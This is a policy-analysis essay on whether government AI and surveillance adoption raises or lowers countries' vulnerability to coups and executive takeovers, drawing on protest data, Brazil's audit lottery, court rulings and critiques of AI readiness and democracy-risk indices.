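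*Far more protests taking place in China than reported* (Tibetan Review, 2026), citing Sky News, reports that about 85% of the events in the monitor's database concern economic grievances and that openly political protests are much rarer. A builder who climbs onto a roof to demand unpaid wages wants his employer and the local government to know who he is, and homeowners protesting outside their own apartment block are also easy to identify. Facial recognition should deter mainly people who need to stay anonymous, such as a student calling for the leader to resign, whose protests would also matter most in a seizure of power.

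Repression can also backfire. In June 2026, residents of Chongqing gathered outside the home of a man whom activists accused of torturing cats and dogs. Police detained some of them on the first day, which brought out more people, and the protest lasted four days before the authorities broke it up. Freedom House has counted at least 30 cases since 2024 in which harm to a person or animal brought hundreds of people onto the streets. In Jiangyou in 2025, a crowd protesting the bullying of a schoolgirl grew into the thousands after a police crackdown, and some people chanted for democracy. Surveillance that looks for known dissidents will have trouble predicting such crowds.

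### Why the age of the technology matters

The facial-recognition contracts in *AI-tocracy* end in 2019, and the dictatorship data end in 2017. Both studies cover a time before a police department could ask a language model to read a year of somebody's messages and summarise their politics. Governments could obtain such tools by 2026. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) describes Anthropic's disclosure that it had disrupted a suspected intelligence operation, aligned with the Chinese government, that misused its Claude models from December 2025. The report also describes Hong Kong's plans for an AI-powered "City Brain". Neither item shows how the newer systems affect unrest.

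Better technology does not necessarily make the measured effects larger, as the internet's record shows. *Modelling temporal dynamics* (2023) compared 151 countries and found that rising internet use went with more anti-government protest in non-democracies from 1990 to 2010. After 2010 the link disappeared, although mobile subscriptions still had a small positive effect. The proposed explanation is that the internet first spread faster than dictators could control it, and that they then caught up. Earlier researchers disagreed about whether the link was positive or negative. One pair found less protest in cities with more internet traffic in autocracies, while another researcher found more protest where a larger share of people were online.

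If police buy AI first and citizens learn to use it later, estimates from the 2010s would overstate the long-run advantage it gives rulers. Those estimates would be too low if language models extend surveillance from faces to conversations.

### Watching officials and officers

According to Frantz and colleagues, coups ended about a third of the 198 dictatorships that fell between 1946 and 2000, while protests ended 16%. Since coups are carried out by insiders, a ruler has at least as much reason to watch them as he does potential protesters.

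Watching for plots used to take many people. East Germany had roughly one spy for every 66 citizens, and any of them could be lazy or disloyal. AI replaces much of that labour. Software can map who meets whom by combining officers' phone locations with entry records from army bases, then compare the map with last year's. If three battalion commanders who have never served together start spending Sundays at the same farmhouse, the software can flag it without an informant. In the earlier secrecy formula, this raises the chance of exposure for the people a plotter has to recruit. It may also deter plots, since an officer who thinks the ruler can see his meetings will hesitate to sound out a colleague.

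The president's aide in the earlier example could accept a list on which one officer in twenty was loyal, but a ruler might accept a much higher share. Imagine 1,000 senior officers, of whom five would join a coup, and software that flags four of those five and 5% of everyone else. About 50 of the 54 officers it flags would be loyal. No court should convict anybody on that evidence, but the ruler doesn't need a conviction. He can post all 54 to distant garrisons, which would remove four of the five potential plotters but annoy the 50 loyal officers. The same method would also find officers who might refuse to close parliament.

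The evidence that rulers use surveillance to check their own officials' loyalty is weaker than the theoretical case that they would. Frantz and colleagues cite research showing that Chinese censors often leave posts about local corruption online so that the central government can see how local officials behave. These complaints help it monitor officials' performance but reveal little about their loyalty. Neither their study nor *AI-tocracy* measured whether watching officers makes coups fail.

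A ruler who puts insiders under surveillance is also vulnerable to the person who runs it. In October 1979 the head of South Korea's intelligence agency shot and killed President Park Chung-hee. That December Chun Doo-hwan, who commanded the military's counter-intelligence service, seized control of the army, and he later became president. His job had included watching other officers for disloyalty. AI could make such a post more dangerous to the ruler, because its holder would know more about everyone else and would need fewer subordinates to use the information. The ruler could have several agencies watch one another, but would then be relying on them not to conspire.

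### Why fewer protests can mean two things

Soldiers often stage coups when mass protests are already under way, as armies did in Egypt in 2013 and Sudan in 2019. Large protests in the capital are visible evidence that the leader has lost support, which helps a plotter win over other officers. Protests also bring troops into the capital, and an order to fire on a crowd gives an officer a reason to change sides. On this reasoning, surveillance that prevents protest should make a coup less likely.

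The studies provide only some of the numbers needed to estimate how much digital repression lowers the risk of a coup by reducing protests. In the middle of the range from Frantz and colleagues, one more point of digital repression cuts the yearly chance of protest from 58% to 53%. If a coup is three times as likely in a year with protests as in a year without them, this lowers the risk of a coup by about 5%. Even if coups happened only in years with protests, the reduction would be about 9%. This is a small benefit to the ruler, though it would be larger if digital repression mostly prevented large protests and left small ones alone.

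The same surveillance also makes an executive takeover easier, much as preventive repression does. A president who no longer expects half a million people to surround the court is more likely to defy its rulings and get away with it. The measured fall in protest therefore suggests a higher risk of executive takeover, even though it also suggests a lower risk of the other kind of seizure.

| Kind of seizure | What fewer protests do to attempts | What fewer protests do to the chance of success |
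|---|---|---|
| Coup against the government | Probably fewer, because officers see less sign that others want the leader gone | Unclear, because plotters lose sympathetic crowds but a lawful government loses its defenders |
| Executive takeover | Probably more, because the leader expects less resistance | Higher, because a check on him is weaker |

Crowds around the Russian parliament in Moscow helped defeat the Soviet coup attempt of August 1991. A country whose people have learned not to protest might see fewer coup attempts but be more vulnerable to those that occur.

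In a dictatorship, surveillance that prevents protest directly helps the ruler to keep power illegitimately. China abolished presidential term limits in March 2018, midway through the period that Beraja and colleagues studied. Their data can't show whether police AI made that step easier, because they tracked unrest by prefecture and the decision was national. But an analyst who treated less unrest as greater stability would have counted the surveillance as an improvement.

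Both studies also count events over a quarter or a year, but a crowd that stops a seizure of power may have only hours to form. When Yoon declared martial law in South Korea, thousands of people went to the National Assembly that night, and some stood in front of military vehicles. A drop in yearly wage disputes would not show whether such people would still come if they expected cameras to identify them.

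## How institutional strength changes the effect of adoption

Most measurements of surveillance's effects come from China and other dictatorships, where few judges would try to stop a police force from buying cameras. The same purchase might do less harm in a country with independent courts, auditors and newspapers. If those bodies adopt AI too, the country might even become less vulnerable to a seizure of power. People who agree that institutions matter disagree about how, but their claims are easy to confuse because they all predict trouble where institutions are weak.

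According to the reversal claim, adoption lowers a state's vulnerability when its institutions are strong, because independent bodies can use AI and act on what it finds. According to the dampening claim, adoption still adds risk, but strong institutions make the added risk smaller. According to the erosion claim, adoption weakens the institutions, because their strength depends partly on officials who can refuse an order, and software may replace those officials. The table gives invented figures for the chance that an attempted executive takeover succeeds.

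| | Before adoption | One year after | Eight years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak institutions, on any of the claims | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Strong institutions, if reversal is right | 11% | 7% | 7% |
| Strong institutions, if dampening is right | 11% | 13% | 13% |
| Strong institutions, if erosion is right | 11% | 7% | 32% |

Reversal requires vulnerability to fall in strong democracies. A finding that AI does less harm in democracies than in dictatorships would not establish reversal, because dampening predicts the same thing. One year of data would not establish it either, because reversal and erosion look identical at that point.

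### What local radio added to Brazil's audits

The Brazilian audit lottery involved no AI, but it is a good test of the main idea behind reversal, that a finding matters only if somebody outside the audit office can use it. *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2008) compares towns audited before and after the mayoral elections of October 2004. In 373 of the audited towns, the mayor was in a first term and could stand again. Auditors examined 205 of these towns before the election and 168 after it, so only voters in the first group could know the results when they voted. Because the lottery decided the timing, the groups should otherwise have been alike.

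Ferraz and Finan counted each town's violations involving rigged purchasing, diverted money or inflated bills. São Francisco do Conde, for example, paid R$5 million for a road worth about R$1 million, and the contractor gave the mayor an apartment.

On average, mayors' chance of re-election was 3.6 percentage points lower when the results were released before the election, a difference well within the range of chance. This average combines gains and losses, because a clean report can help a mayor whom voters had assumed was corrupt. The effect also depended on whether the town had its own AM radio station, and only about 27% of towns did. The table gives the estimated change in a mayor's chance of re-election, in percentage points.

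| What the auditors found | No local station | One local station |
|---|---|---|
| No violations | −6 | +17 |
| Three violations | −4 | −16 |

The audit findings had little effect on elections in towns without a radio station. In towns with one, honest mayors gained votes and corrupt mayors lost them. The audits followed the same procedure everywhere, so the difference came from whether anyone local told voters the results.

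Both estimates for towns with a station are imprecise, significant only at the 10% level. When the sample leaves out the few towns with more than five violations, the loss at three violations grows to 29 points and is significant at about the 5% level. The lottery didn't assign radio stations, so towns that have one may differ in other ways. To check for this, Ferraz and Finan let the effect of an audit vary with literacy, income, inequality, political competition and the presence of a judge, and the radio result held. It also held when they measured how many households owned a radio.

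AI could help an audit office produce many more findings like these, but it would not supply the local radio stations that broadcast them. If the Brazilian pattern carries over, better auditing reduces vulnerability where independent media or courts can use the findings, and does almost nothing elsewhere. The study measured how voters punished mayors for ordinary theft in elections the mayors could not cancel, but a president in the middle of a takeover may be able to cancel an election or close a radio station.

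### Judges and councils that stopped a system

Courts have sometimes blocked surveillance systems. In April 2022 a judge suspended facial recognition in the city of Buenos Aires, where police were supposed to use the cameras only to find fugitives. The list of fugitives held tens of thousands of names, but the city had made millions of requests for people's data to the national identity registry, including data on politicians and judges. The city denied spying on anyone. Evidence of the requests was available because the registry belonged to the federal government, which the city did not control. The auditor in the opening example lacked this protection because the president's office held the only log.

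Other rulings had varying effects. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legal basis for SyRI, a Dutch system that linked government records to flag possible benefit fraud, and the government did not appeal. That August the Court of Appeal in London found that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much freedom to choose whom to look for. The force rewrote its rules and resumed using the cameras. Kenya's High Court halted a national digital identity card in 2021 because the government had not assessed the risks to personal data. Two years later the government introduced a successor, and opponents went back to court.

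Legislatures can act before anyone has been harmed. San Francisco's board of supervisors banned the city's use of facial recognition in 2019, although voters loosened the rules on police surveillance in 2024. A local ban also does not bind national agencies, such as the US immigration authorities. Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, notes recent scrutiny of tools that would help immigration officers choose whom to deport.

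These cases are better evidence that strong institutions limit the risk added by AI adoption than that they make adoption reduce vulnerability. A court that bans a system at best returns the country to its earlier level of risk, and a court that imposes conditions leaves some of the added risk in place. Vulnerability can fall below its starting point only if courts or auditors also gain something from AI. None of the rulings concerned an attempt to seize power, and a ruler who ignores constitutional judgments could presumably ignore these too.

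### Countries in the middle

Many countries have courts and elections that work only partly. According to V-Dem figures in Fortune (2026), 41% of the world's people live in countries that are becoming more autocratic. PRIO's commentary argues that purchased surveillance helps these governments most. China spent decades building its system on top of neighbourhood committees, local officials and police stations. Governments without such a network could not have copied that system, but they can now buy cameras, facial recognition and a control room as a package. Established dictatorships already have other ways to watch people, so AI adds less to their power.

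That account also contains a reason for doubt. If the Chinese system relies on committees that know every household, a government that buys only the cameras gets the easier half of the system. Somebody still has to visit the person the software identifies. The argument is more convincing for a government that has a loyal police force but lacks information than for one whose police are few or disobedient.

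The best available data are in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), which covers 1,636 sales of surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. Autocracies and weak democracies were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in a year when unrest was one standard deviation higher. Mature democracies showed no such pattern.

The researchers then examined election quality, using an index that covers whether the opposition can run, media bias, peaceful voting and the presence of monitors. Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, one standard deviation more purchases from China in years of high unrest was associated with a fall of 0.56 in the index between the mid-2000s and about 2020. That is a large fall, since the index's standard deviation among such countries is about 0.6. Among 45 mature democracies, the estimate ranged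 from −0.16 to +0.29 depending on the controls. The only estimate clearly different from zero was a small improvement, which disappeared once the researchers added controls. The data therefore can't distinguish reversal from dampening. They also cover police surveillance, while reversal concerns AI used by overseers.

Beraja and colleagues think the purchases and the decline may both result from a government's decision to tighten control, and they don't claim that the purchases caused the decline. They found that the same kinds of government also bought more Chinese weapons in years of unrest. Purchases of American surveillance AI were associated with a similar but less certain decline, so the pattern isn't limited to Chinese products.

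Beraja and colleagues also counted later changes of regime. Only 1 of the 21 heavier buyers became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 lighter buyers. With so few cases, a gap at least this large in that direction would arise by chance about one time in nine. The data also group weak democracies with full dictatorships, so they don't directly test PRIO's claim that the two differ. If PRIO is right, separate estimates for the two groups should show that most of the decline occurred in weak democracies.

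The Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre, found that 11 African governments had spent at least $2 billion on smart city surveillance technology, including $470 million by Nigeria, $456 million by Mauritius and $219 million by Kenya (Inter Press Service, *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa to Spy on Citizens*, 2026). Its researchers told the South China Morning Post that governments often used the systems against opponents where legal oversight was weak. *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (Bencherif, 2026) reports that the researchers found little evidence that the cameras cut crime, and that the cameras were concentrated in areas where opposition parties organise. Their placement is good evidence that they are meant for monitoring the opposition, but it doesn't show that they are effective.

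Several governments that bought these systems still lost power. Zambia and Ghana had each spent more than $250 million on them, according to the Institute of Development Studies, but Zambia's president lost the 2021 election and Ghana's ruling party lost in 2024. In Mauritius, the opposition won 60 of the 62 elected seats in 2024. Kenyan authorities used surveillance during that year's youth-led protests against a tax bill, according to a researcher quoted by iAfrica, but the president still withdrew the bill.

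Hungary's government bought the phone spyware Pegasus, and in 2025 parliament allowed police to use facial recognition against people attending banned events, including Budapest's Pride march. A huge crowd marched anyway. Chatham House's *Hungary election* (2026) reports that in April 2026 voters ended Viktor Orbán's 16 years in power and gave his opponents nearly 70% of the seats.

Uganda is the clearest case on the other side. In a report described by Kisakye, the campaign group Unwanted Witness claims that Huawei helped the state hack the opposition leader's messages in 2018, and that mass arrests followed around the 2021 election. Because these are a campaign group's allegations, and President Yoweri Museveni had ruled for over three decades before that election, it is hard to say how much the technology has helped him stay in power.

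These examples are not a representative sample, and a ruler who lost an election might have lost by more without surveillance. But they suggest that in countries with competitive elections, cameras and spyware have not been enough to keep a government in office. PRIO's argument remains plausible for governments that already control the courts and the vote count, but a weak democracy that buys surveillance will not necessarily become a dictatorship.

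Surveillance equipment also stays in place when a government loses an election. PRIO points out that a facial-recognition network connected to a national identity database is difficult to dismantle whoever wins. Zambia's new president, whom police had jailed when he was in opposition, signed cyber laws in 2025 that critics said gave the state too much power to intercept messages. Even if a careful government leaves a surveillance system unused, a less careful successor could inherit it.

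### Why capacity is not constraint

A state can become much more capable without its institutions getting better at constraining rulers. The two are hard to separate when comparing countries, because rich democracies usually have both. Brazil's audit lottery separated them better than most data do, because towns with and without a radio station were audited equally well.

Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows how a state's capacity can rise at the expense of constraint. From 2016, software averaged the annual income in welfare recipients' tax records over the year, compared it with the earnings they had reported, and demanded repayment when the two disagreed. Officials had previously checked such discrepancies themselves. The software was simple and used no AI, but the welfare agency's caseload rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

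Australia's independent courts and free press eventually ended the scheme, which fits dampening, but this took years, while the agency had needed only months to expand it. Members of the appeals tribunal ruled against the method from 2017, but the tribunal did not publish decisions of that kind, and the government neither appealed nor stopped using the method. The government conceded in the Federal Court only in November 2019, and later agreed to refund A$721 million to 373,000 people.

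State capacity and constraints on power can also rise together if the institutions that impose the constraints gain the new capacity. A court with a ten-year backlog can't restrain a government that needs only five years to carry out its plans. Software that sorts the backlog and finds relevant precedents would make that court a better check on power, as long as the ministry of justice doesn't run the software. Adoption in a tax office wouldn't strengthen such checks, even if it made the whole government look more competent. Measures of administrative efficiency are therefore a poor way to judge whether institutions are strong enough to reverse the effect of AI.

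### How institutions can erode while adoption goes on

The erosion claim is the hardest to test because the benefits and harms of adoption arrive at different times. In the earlier example, a president needs ten officials, each with a 20% chance of refusing, so all ten comply about 11% of the time. Suppose the government automates one of the ten posts every year, and from the first year auditors with AI stop half of the orders that would otherwise go through.

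| Years after adoption | Officials still needed | Chance that all comply | Chance that the order succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 11% | 11% |
| 1 | 9 | 13% | 7% |
| 3 | 7 | 21% | 10% |
| 5 | 5 | 33% | 16% |
| 8 | 2 | 64% | 32% |

After one year, the risk would be more than a third lower than before adoption. By the fourth year it would be higher than at the start, and by the eighth it would have almost tripled. Each lost post also does more damage than the last, because each remaining official matters more as the others leave. Losing the first post raises the chance that everyone complies by 3 percentage points, and losing the eighth raises it by 13. Extending the first year's trend in a straight line would therefore badly underestimate the later harm.

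The lag depends on how quickly posts disappear. If a government cuts posts only by not replacing people who leave, and 5% leave each year, half the posts will remain after about 13 years. Mass dismissals could shorten this to months. *AI-tocracy* found that police hiring fell a year after the purchases. This is the only step in the process that has been measured, so staffing may begin to change quickly.

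Yearly ratings of institutions are likely to miss this kind of erosion, because officials' willingness to refuse orders leaves no record until it is tested. Experts who can see whether a president obeyed a court last year can't easily see whether a treasury clerk would have refused an order that never came, or that the clerk's post no longer exists. South Korea's defences in December 2024 depended partly on commanders whose willingness to disobey was unknown until that night. El-Hage, Jamal and Piaggio (2026), who were introducing a rival classification, make a related and valid criticism of composite democracy scores, which they say can struggle to catch the moment when a democracy breaks down through small steps by its own leaders.

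The erosion claim also has weaknesses. Software mostly replaces clerks, while judges, legislators and generals are likely to keep their posts for longer. An official who refuses an order may be protecting a bribe or obstructing a lawful elected government, so removing that official sometimes improves oversight. If one technician running the system replaces ten clerks, that technician can also refuse orders, although a usurper then has only one person to win over.

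Trade data provide some indirect evidence against rapid erosion. Beraja and colleagues followed election quality for more than a decade, long enough for some delayed damage to appear, and found no consistent decline in mature democracies that bought surveillance AI from China. But cameras replace few officials outside the police, and the purchases studied ended in 2021. Language models that draft decisions, check payments and answer citizens could replace many more of the officials who might refuse to help seize power, and governments have not used them long enough to show the effects after eight years.

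A legislature could slow erosion by requiring a named person to approve certain actions, such as suspending a judge's pay or moving troops into the capital. The person would need time to examine each case, protection from dismissal and some practice at refusing. An official who has approved ten thousand correct recommendations may approve the next one without reading it, and a yearly count of human approvals would not show that this had happened.

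## How existing country indices count AI

People who build country indices mostly use figures that governments, international bodies and survey firms already publish, because it is hard to count the clerks who could still refuse an order or the auditors who have their own software. The published figures describe AI in very different ways, and the choice among them can determine, before any analysis, whether AI appears to protect a country.

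### The CORDA pilot index

The existing index closest to the subject is the CORDA pilot index (2026), in which four researchers scored 27 countries on how exposed they are to democratic backsliding that AI makes worse. Backsliding largely overlaps with gradual executive takeover. The index isn't designed to measure the risk of a military coup or a seizure by a company, and its designers call it an early pilot.

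It is organised around five "drivers". Economic inequality covers mass job losses and states relying on revenue from AI instead of income tax, much as some states rely on oil. The information environment covers fake content and targeted propaganda. Elite defection covers the concentration of wealth and the breakdown of relationships through which elites have shared power. State capacity covers AI developing faster than governments can regulate it, and polarisation covers social media algorithms that amplify outrage.

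Some of these indicators can be misleading about the risk of a seizure of power. The South Korean commanders who held back in December 2024 in effect defected from their president, which helped protect the state.

The index combines 29 indicators specific to AI with 88 others on the health of democracy. It rescales each one between its lowest and highest value (min-max scaling), then uses simple averages to combine the indicators into drivers and the drivers into a score. Min-max scores depend on which countries are included. If the lowest value of an indicator is 20 and the highest is 80, a country at 50 gets 0.5. Adding a new country with a value of 0 would raise that to about 0.63, although nothing in the first country had changed.

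An indicator counts towards a country's score only if data exist for that country. This is meant to avoid penalising countries for gaps, but it amounts to assuming that the missing indicator would have matched the average of the others. Suppose a country scores 0.8 on each of three indicators and would score 0.2 on a fourth, the openness of its police software, but doesn't disclose the information needed to score it. Secrecy raises its average from 0.65 to 0.8. A 30% threshold for missing data limits the problem but doesn't remove it.

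Denmark scored highest at 86.2 and China lowest at 28.6, with a higher score meaning less exposure. All of the top ten were liberal democracies. Polarization was the lowest-scoring driver in every country in the top two thirds. Low scores in the bottom third came mainly from economic inequality and state capacity.

The designers also tried a geometric mean, which multiplies the driver scores together and takes a root, so one low score pulls the result down more. A hypothetical country that scores 90 on four drivers and 40 on the fifth has a simple average of 80, ahead of a country that scores 78 on all five. Its geometric mean is 76.5, which puts it behind. New Zealand, which is relatively weak on polarization, fell from 10th to 19th under the geometric mean. The ranking hardly changed when the designers varied how they filled gaps in the data, scaled indicators or set weights. None of these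 tests changes whether AI counts for or against a country.

### What CORDA leaves out about AI

The designers chose to study only how AI pushes a country towards authoritarian rule. They say later versions should include benefits, such as tools for fact-checking and public deliberation. They acknowledge their state capacity driver leaves out AI inside the executive branch. Forethought and others argue that such AI could remove bureaucratic checks. The designers know of this argument but find the danger hard to measure because it depends on how a government deploys its systems.

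The pilot therefore omits both the auditor's gains and the loss of officials who might refuse an order. Denmark's high score is evidence that it is a healthy democracy by the designers' measures, but it gives almost no information about whether adopting more AI would make Danish ministries safer or more dangerous.

The designers included the democracy indicators so that a given level of AI capability would count more heavily against an authoritarian state than against a democracy. They based this on a colleague's unpublished finding that AI starts to threaten democracy at lower capability levels where power is already concentrated.

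A simple average can't do this. Let D be the health of a country's democracy and A the danger from its AI, each between 0 and 1, and suppose

Score = (D + (1 − A)) / 2

The table shows what happens to two invented countries when A rises from 0.2 to 0.6.

| | D | Score when A is 0.2 | Score when A is 0.6 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong democracy | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Autocracy | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

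The autocracy scores 0.30 less than the democracy at both levels of AI, because the index penalizes autocracy regardless of how much AI a country has. The extra AI lowers both countries' scores by 0.20. Splitting D and A into 117 indicators doesn't change this, apart from the small shifts in weight that missing data cause.

The geometric mean would not have helped either. With the same figures, the extra AI would lower the democracy's score by 0.25 and the autocracy's by only 0.14, the opposite of what the designers wanted. To make the effect of AI depend on institutions in the intended direction, an index needs a term that combines the two.

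### Separating exposure from defence

Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, sort a country's indicators into three groups and don't combine them into a total score. Vulnerability is the set of background conditions that make a society more susceptible to harm. Coping capacity is what it can use to respond and recover immediately after a shock. Adaptive capacity covers policies and other measures that reduce the risk over the medium to long term. Vulnerability here is narrower than the chance that a seizure succeeds, because that chance also depends on how the defenders respond. They considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would follow if society made no meaningful response, but decided this would be too hard to measure.

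They worked through two risks, cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks, and counted technology in two parts of the cyberattack assessment. Reliance on digital services, which they would measure by internet use and online banking, adds to vulnerability. Government adoption of AI tools that find and fix security flaws adds to adaptive capacity. A ministry that moves its work online and buys AI to guard it would therefore add to both vulnerability and adaptive capacity.

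Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, where about 97% of people use the internet and only 15% of government bodies met the required cybersecurity practices in 2024. That July, a faulty update from the American security firm CrowdStrike disrupted Australian banks, airlines and police, at a cost of more than A$1 billion. This accident showed how much one supplier can disable. Gandhi and colleagues couldn't say whether Australia was doing well, because they had no comparable figures for other countries and no definition of adequate resilience.

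The framework doesn't cover seizures of power, but one could extend it by adding a column for each kind. For an executive takeover, payments that no clerk has to approve and a single AI supplier for every ministry would count as vulnerability. Judges able to rule within hours and an audit office with its own software would count as coping capacity. A law that gives parliament its own copy of the logs would count as adaptive capacity.

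Software that monitors army officers would need different entries in different columns because it helps a government cope with a coup but makes an executive takeover easier. This difference is easy to miss. The prototype lists AI-enabled counterterrorism tools as a strength, which is reasonable if the threat is nerve gas, but a president could use the same tools to find a disloyal general. Averaging the three groups into one number would also lose most of the advantage of separating them.

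### Readiness and preparedness scores

Either approach needs data on AI adoption for many countries. The Government AI Readiness Index, published by the British consultancy Oxford Insights, has the widest coverage. Its latest edition (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026) scores 195 countries on 69 indicators, grouped into six pillars, to measure how far a government can "harness AI to benefit the public". Earlier editions measured how ready a government was to use AI in public services, so changes in rank between editions, such as China's rise from 23rd to 8th and Spain's from 31st to 13th, are a poor guide to changes in adoption. Oxford Insights also had to replace the version it published in December 2025, which contained incorrect scores and rankings.

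Three of the pillars have names that an index of vulnerability might seem to need.

| Country | Governance | Public sector adoption | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 94.02 | 85.26 | 90.01 |
| Saudi Arabia | 93.21 | 88.62 | 57.39 |
| China | 91.14 | 49.02 | 77.34 |
| New Zealand | 71.88 | 64.32 | 64.30 |
| Uganda | 45.75 | 70.84 | 33.65 |

China and Saudi Arabia score far above New Zealand and close to Denmark on the governance pillar. Iida and colleagues define the pillar by whether a government has clear principles for AI and the public sector practices and structures to promote them. They say their measures also account for rights and freedoms. But a government can publish excellent AI principles while its courts never rule against it, so the pillar can't be used as a measure of institutional strength.

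The adoption scores are stranger, with China well below Uganda even though Chinese police have bought facial recognition on a large scale. The pillar's score depends on whether a country's digital policy encourages trials of AI and on evidence of wider use in its government's online services, so police cameras may barely affect it. Iida and colleagues say China's overall position probably understates its capabilities, partly because outsiders have little access to data on what it has deployed.

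The pillar scores also don't distinguish between users within a government. Two countries could both score 80 on adoption even if only the president's staff have accounts in one, while auditors have their own in the other.

The IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* is even further from measuring adoption. It covers 174 economies as of 2023, although in December 2024 the IMF withdrew the overall scores of nine of them, including Taiwan and Afghanistan, because too much data was missing. The score is a simple average of four dimensions: digital infrastructure, human capital and labour policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. The indicators include fixed telephone lines, the reliability of the post, the share of women among science graduates and the average tariff. There is a reason for including each one; a good postal service, for example, depends on the logistics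 and skilled workers that AI adoption also needs. But none of the indicators counts AI systems in use, so the index can't show who controls them.

The IMF advises against using its AI Preparedness Index to rank countries because some indicators rest on people's perceptions. IndiaAI's *IMF's new AI Preparedness Index tracks 174 economies including India* nevertheless ranked India 72nd, with a score of 0.49 against Singapore's 0.80. The designer of a vulnerability index would probably use the scores in a similar way, because averaging them into an index treats small differences between countries as real.

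### Surveys, surveillance inventories and registers

Surveys of officials come closer to measuring actual use. ITIF's Google-sponsored *Public Sector AI Adoption Index* (2026) draws on a survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries, covering their enthusiasm, confidence, training, access to approved tools, and how far AI is part of their daily work. Saudi Arabia came first, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *Saudi Arabia ranks first globally in public sector AI adoption*.

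Enthusiasm is not the same as adoption, and a Saudi official may hesitate to sound unenthusiastic about something the government promotes. The research firm Public First, which produced the index, questioned about 300 people in each country. Even with a random sample of that size, a reported share of 50% could be off by nearly 6 percentage points. Only 36% of all respondents worked for national government, which is too few to compare a country's treasury with its audit office, the comparison that matters here.

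The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* also relies on a questionnaire that central governments fill in about themselves. It scores their use of AI in operations, policymaking and public services, as well as their strategies, oversight bodies and openness about algorithms. The United States and Germany did not take part. An index designer would want the separate answers, because a total would give similar scores to a government that uses a lot of AI with little oversight and one that uses little AI with a lot of oversight.

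Inventories of surveillance technology cover the police and security services, which readiness scores mostly miss. The best known is the AI Global Surveillance Index, which the political scientist Steven Feldstein compiled for the Carnegie Endowment in 2019. He recorded smart city platforms, facial recognition and smart policing, and found at least one of them in 75 of 176 countries. His 2022 update covers 179 countries. The index lists suppliers, so it gives some evidence of dependence on foreign companies. It doesn't separate lawful uses from abuses, and an entry for facial recognition could mean a trial in one airport or a national network.

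Feldstein found AI surveillance in 51% of advanced democracies and 37% of closed autocracies. Richer countries can afford more of it, but he also relied on open sources, and journalists in democracies are freer to report what the police have bought. His count may therefore miss some autocracies where nobody could safely write about these systems.

Registers have a similar weakness, since they record only what governments disclose. American federal agencies have had to list their uses of AI since an executive order of December 2020, and the lists for 2024 contained more than 1,700 entries. They show which agency is responsible and often whether a contractor built the system, details that no readiness score includes, but they leave out intelligence agencies and military systems. Britain made a similar register compulsory for central departments, but a parliamentary committee counted only 33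 records in January 2025. The EU's AI Act will require public authorities to register many high-risk systems, but entries on policing, migration and border control will go into a section closed to the public.

A long AI register can mean that a government uses a lot of AI or that it is unusually honest about it. If an index counted entries as adoption, a state that hid its systems would appear to have none. Registers are better for finding out who holds a system in a country that discloses well.

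Procurement records may be the best available source on who controls AI, because the buyer is listed in the contract as well as the seller. This is how Beraja and colleagues could compare police AI with hospital AI in China. Brazil's auditors went further by publishing the share of ALICE's users in each branch of government. Figures like these would let an index designer score auditors' AI separately from the executive's, but no source described here provides them for most countries.

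### Why readiness can make AI look protective

Any index that uses readiness scores inherits their close connection with wealth. The World Bank notes that high-income countries dominate the top of the IMF's index, while most low- and middle-income countries trail far behind. Some of the connection comes from how the scores are built. *Data Critique*, a project at the University of California, Los Angeles, explains that the 2024 edition of the readiness index was a plain average of three pillars: government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. Two thirds of a country's score therefore came from the last two pillars, which tend to be stronger in rich countries, whatever the government was doing with AI.

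The IMF's preparedness score also measures the quality of government. A quarter of the score comes from its regulation and ethics dimension, which includes government effectiveness and "voice and accountability", a measure of how freely citizens can speak and choose their leaders. A correlation between high preparedness and fewer seizures of power would therefore partly reflect accountable government.

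In a hypothetical group of four countries, two have strong institutions and AI readiness scores of 70 and 80, and takeover attempts there would succeed 10% and 12% of the time, respectively. The other two have weak institutions and scores of 30 and 40, with success rates of 50% and 55%. Higher readiness goes with much lower vulnerability across all four countries, but with slightly higher vulnerability within each pair.

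In a simple regression of vulnerability on readiness, the estimated effect is

b = β_AI + β_inst × d

where β_AI is the true effect of one point of readiness, β_inst is the effect of one point of institutional strength, and d is how much institutional strength rises, on average, with each point of readiness. Suppose AI adds 0.2 points of vulnerability, institutions remove 0.8, and d is 0.7. Then b = 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.7 = −0.36. A country that is 10 points readier would look 3.6 points safer, although its AI had made it 2 points more vulnerable.

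The usual remedy is to compare countries whose institutions are equally strong. But if the ratings of institutions are rough, some of the institutions' effect will still be mistaken for an effect of AI. The comparison also requires countries that combine high AI readiness with weak checks on their rulers, and there are few. Singapore, China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates all rank in the top 20 for readiness, but each has other features that could affect a seizure of power, such as a ruling family or oil money, so an estimate that depended on them would be fragile.

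Another option is to remove the part of the score that wealth explains. The World Bank describes research that compares each country's preparedness with the level its economic structure would predict, to find countries that do better than expected. A designer could use that gap instead of the raw score. But a country may exceed the predicted level because it is unusually well governed, in which case the gap would still make AI look protective. The gap might also reflect only better schools or cheaper internet access, since the IMF's index doesn't count AI systems.

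## How an index can let the effect of AI change sign

Even with better data on who uses AI, an index designer must still choose a formula, and most formulas determine in advance whether adoption can lower a country's score. In the earlier table of two invented countries, the designer had to give AI the same sign in both. A formula can instead let the sign depend on something the designer measures, such as how strong a country's institutions are or who holds its AI systems.

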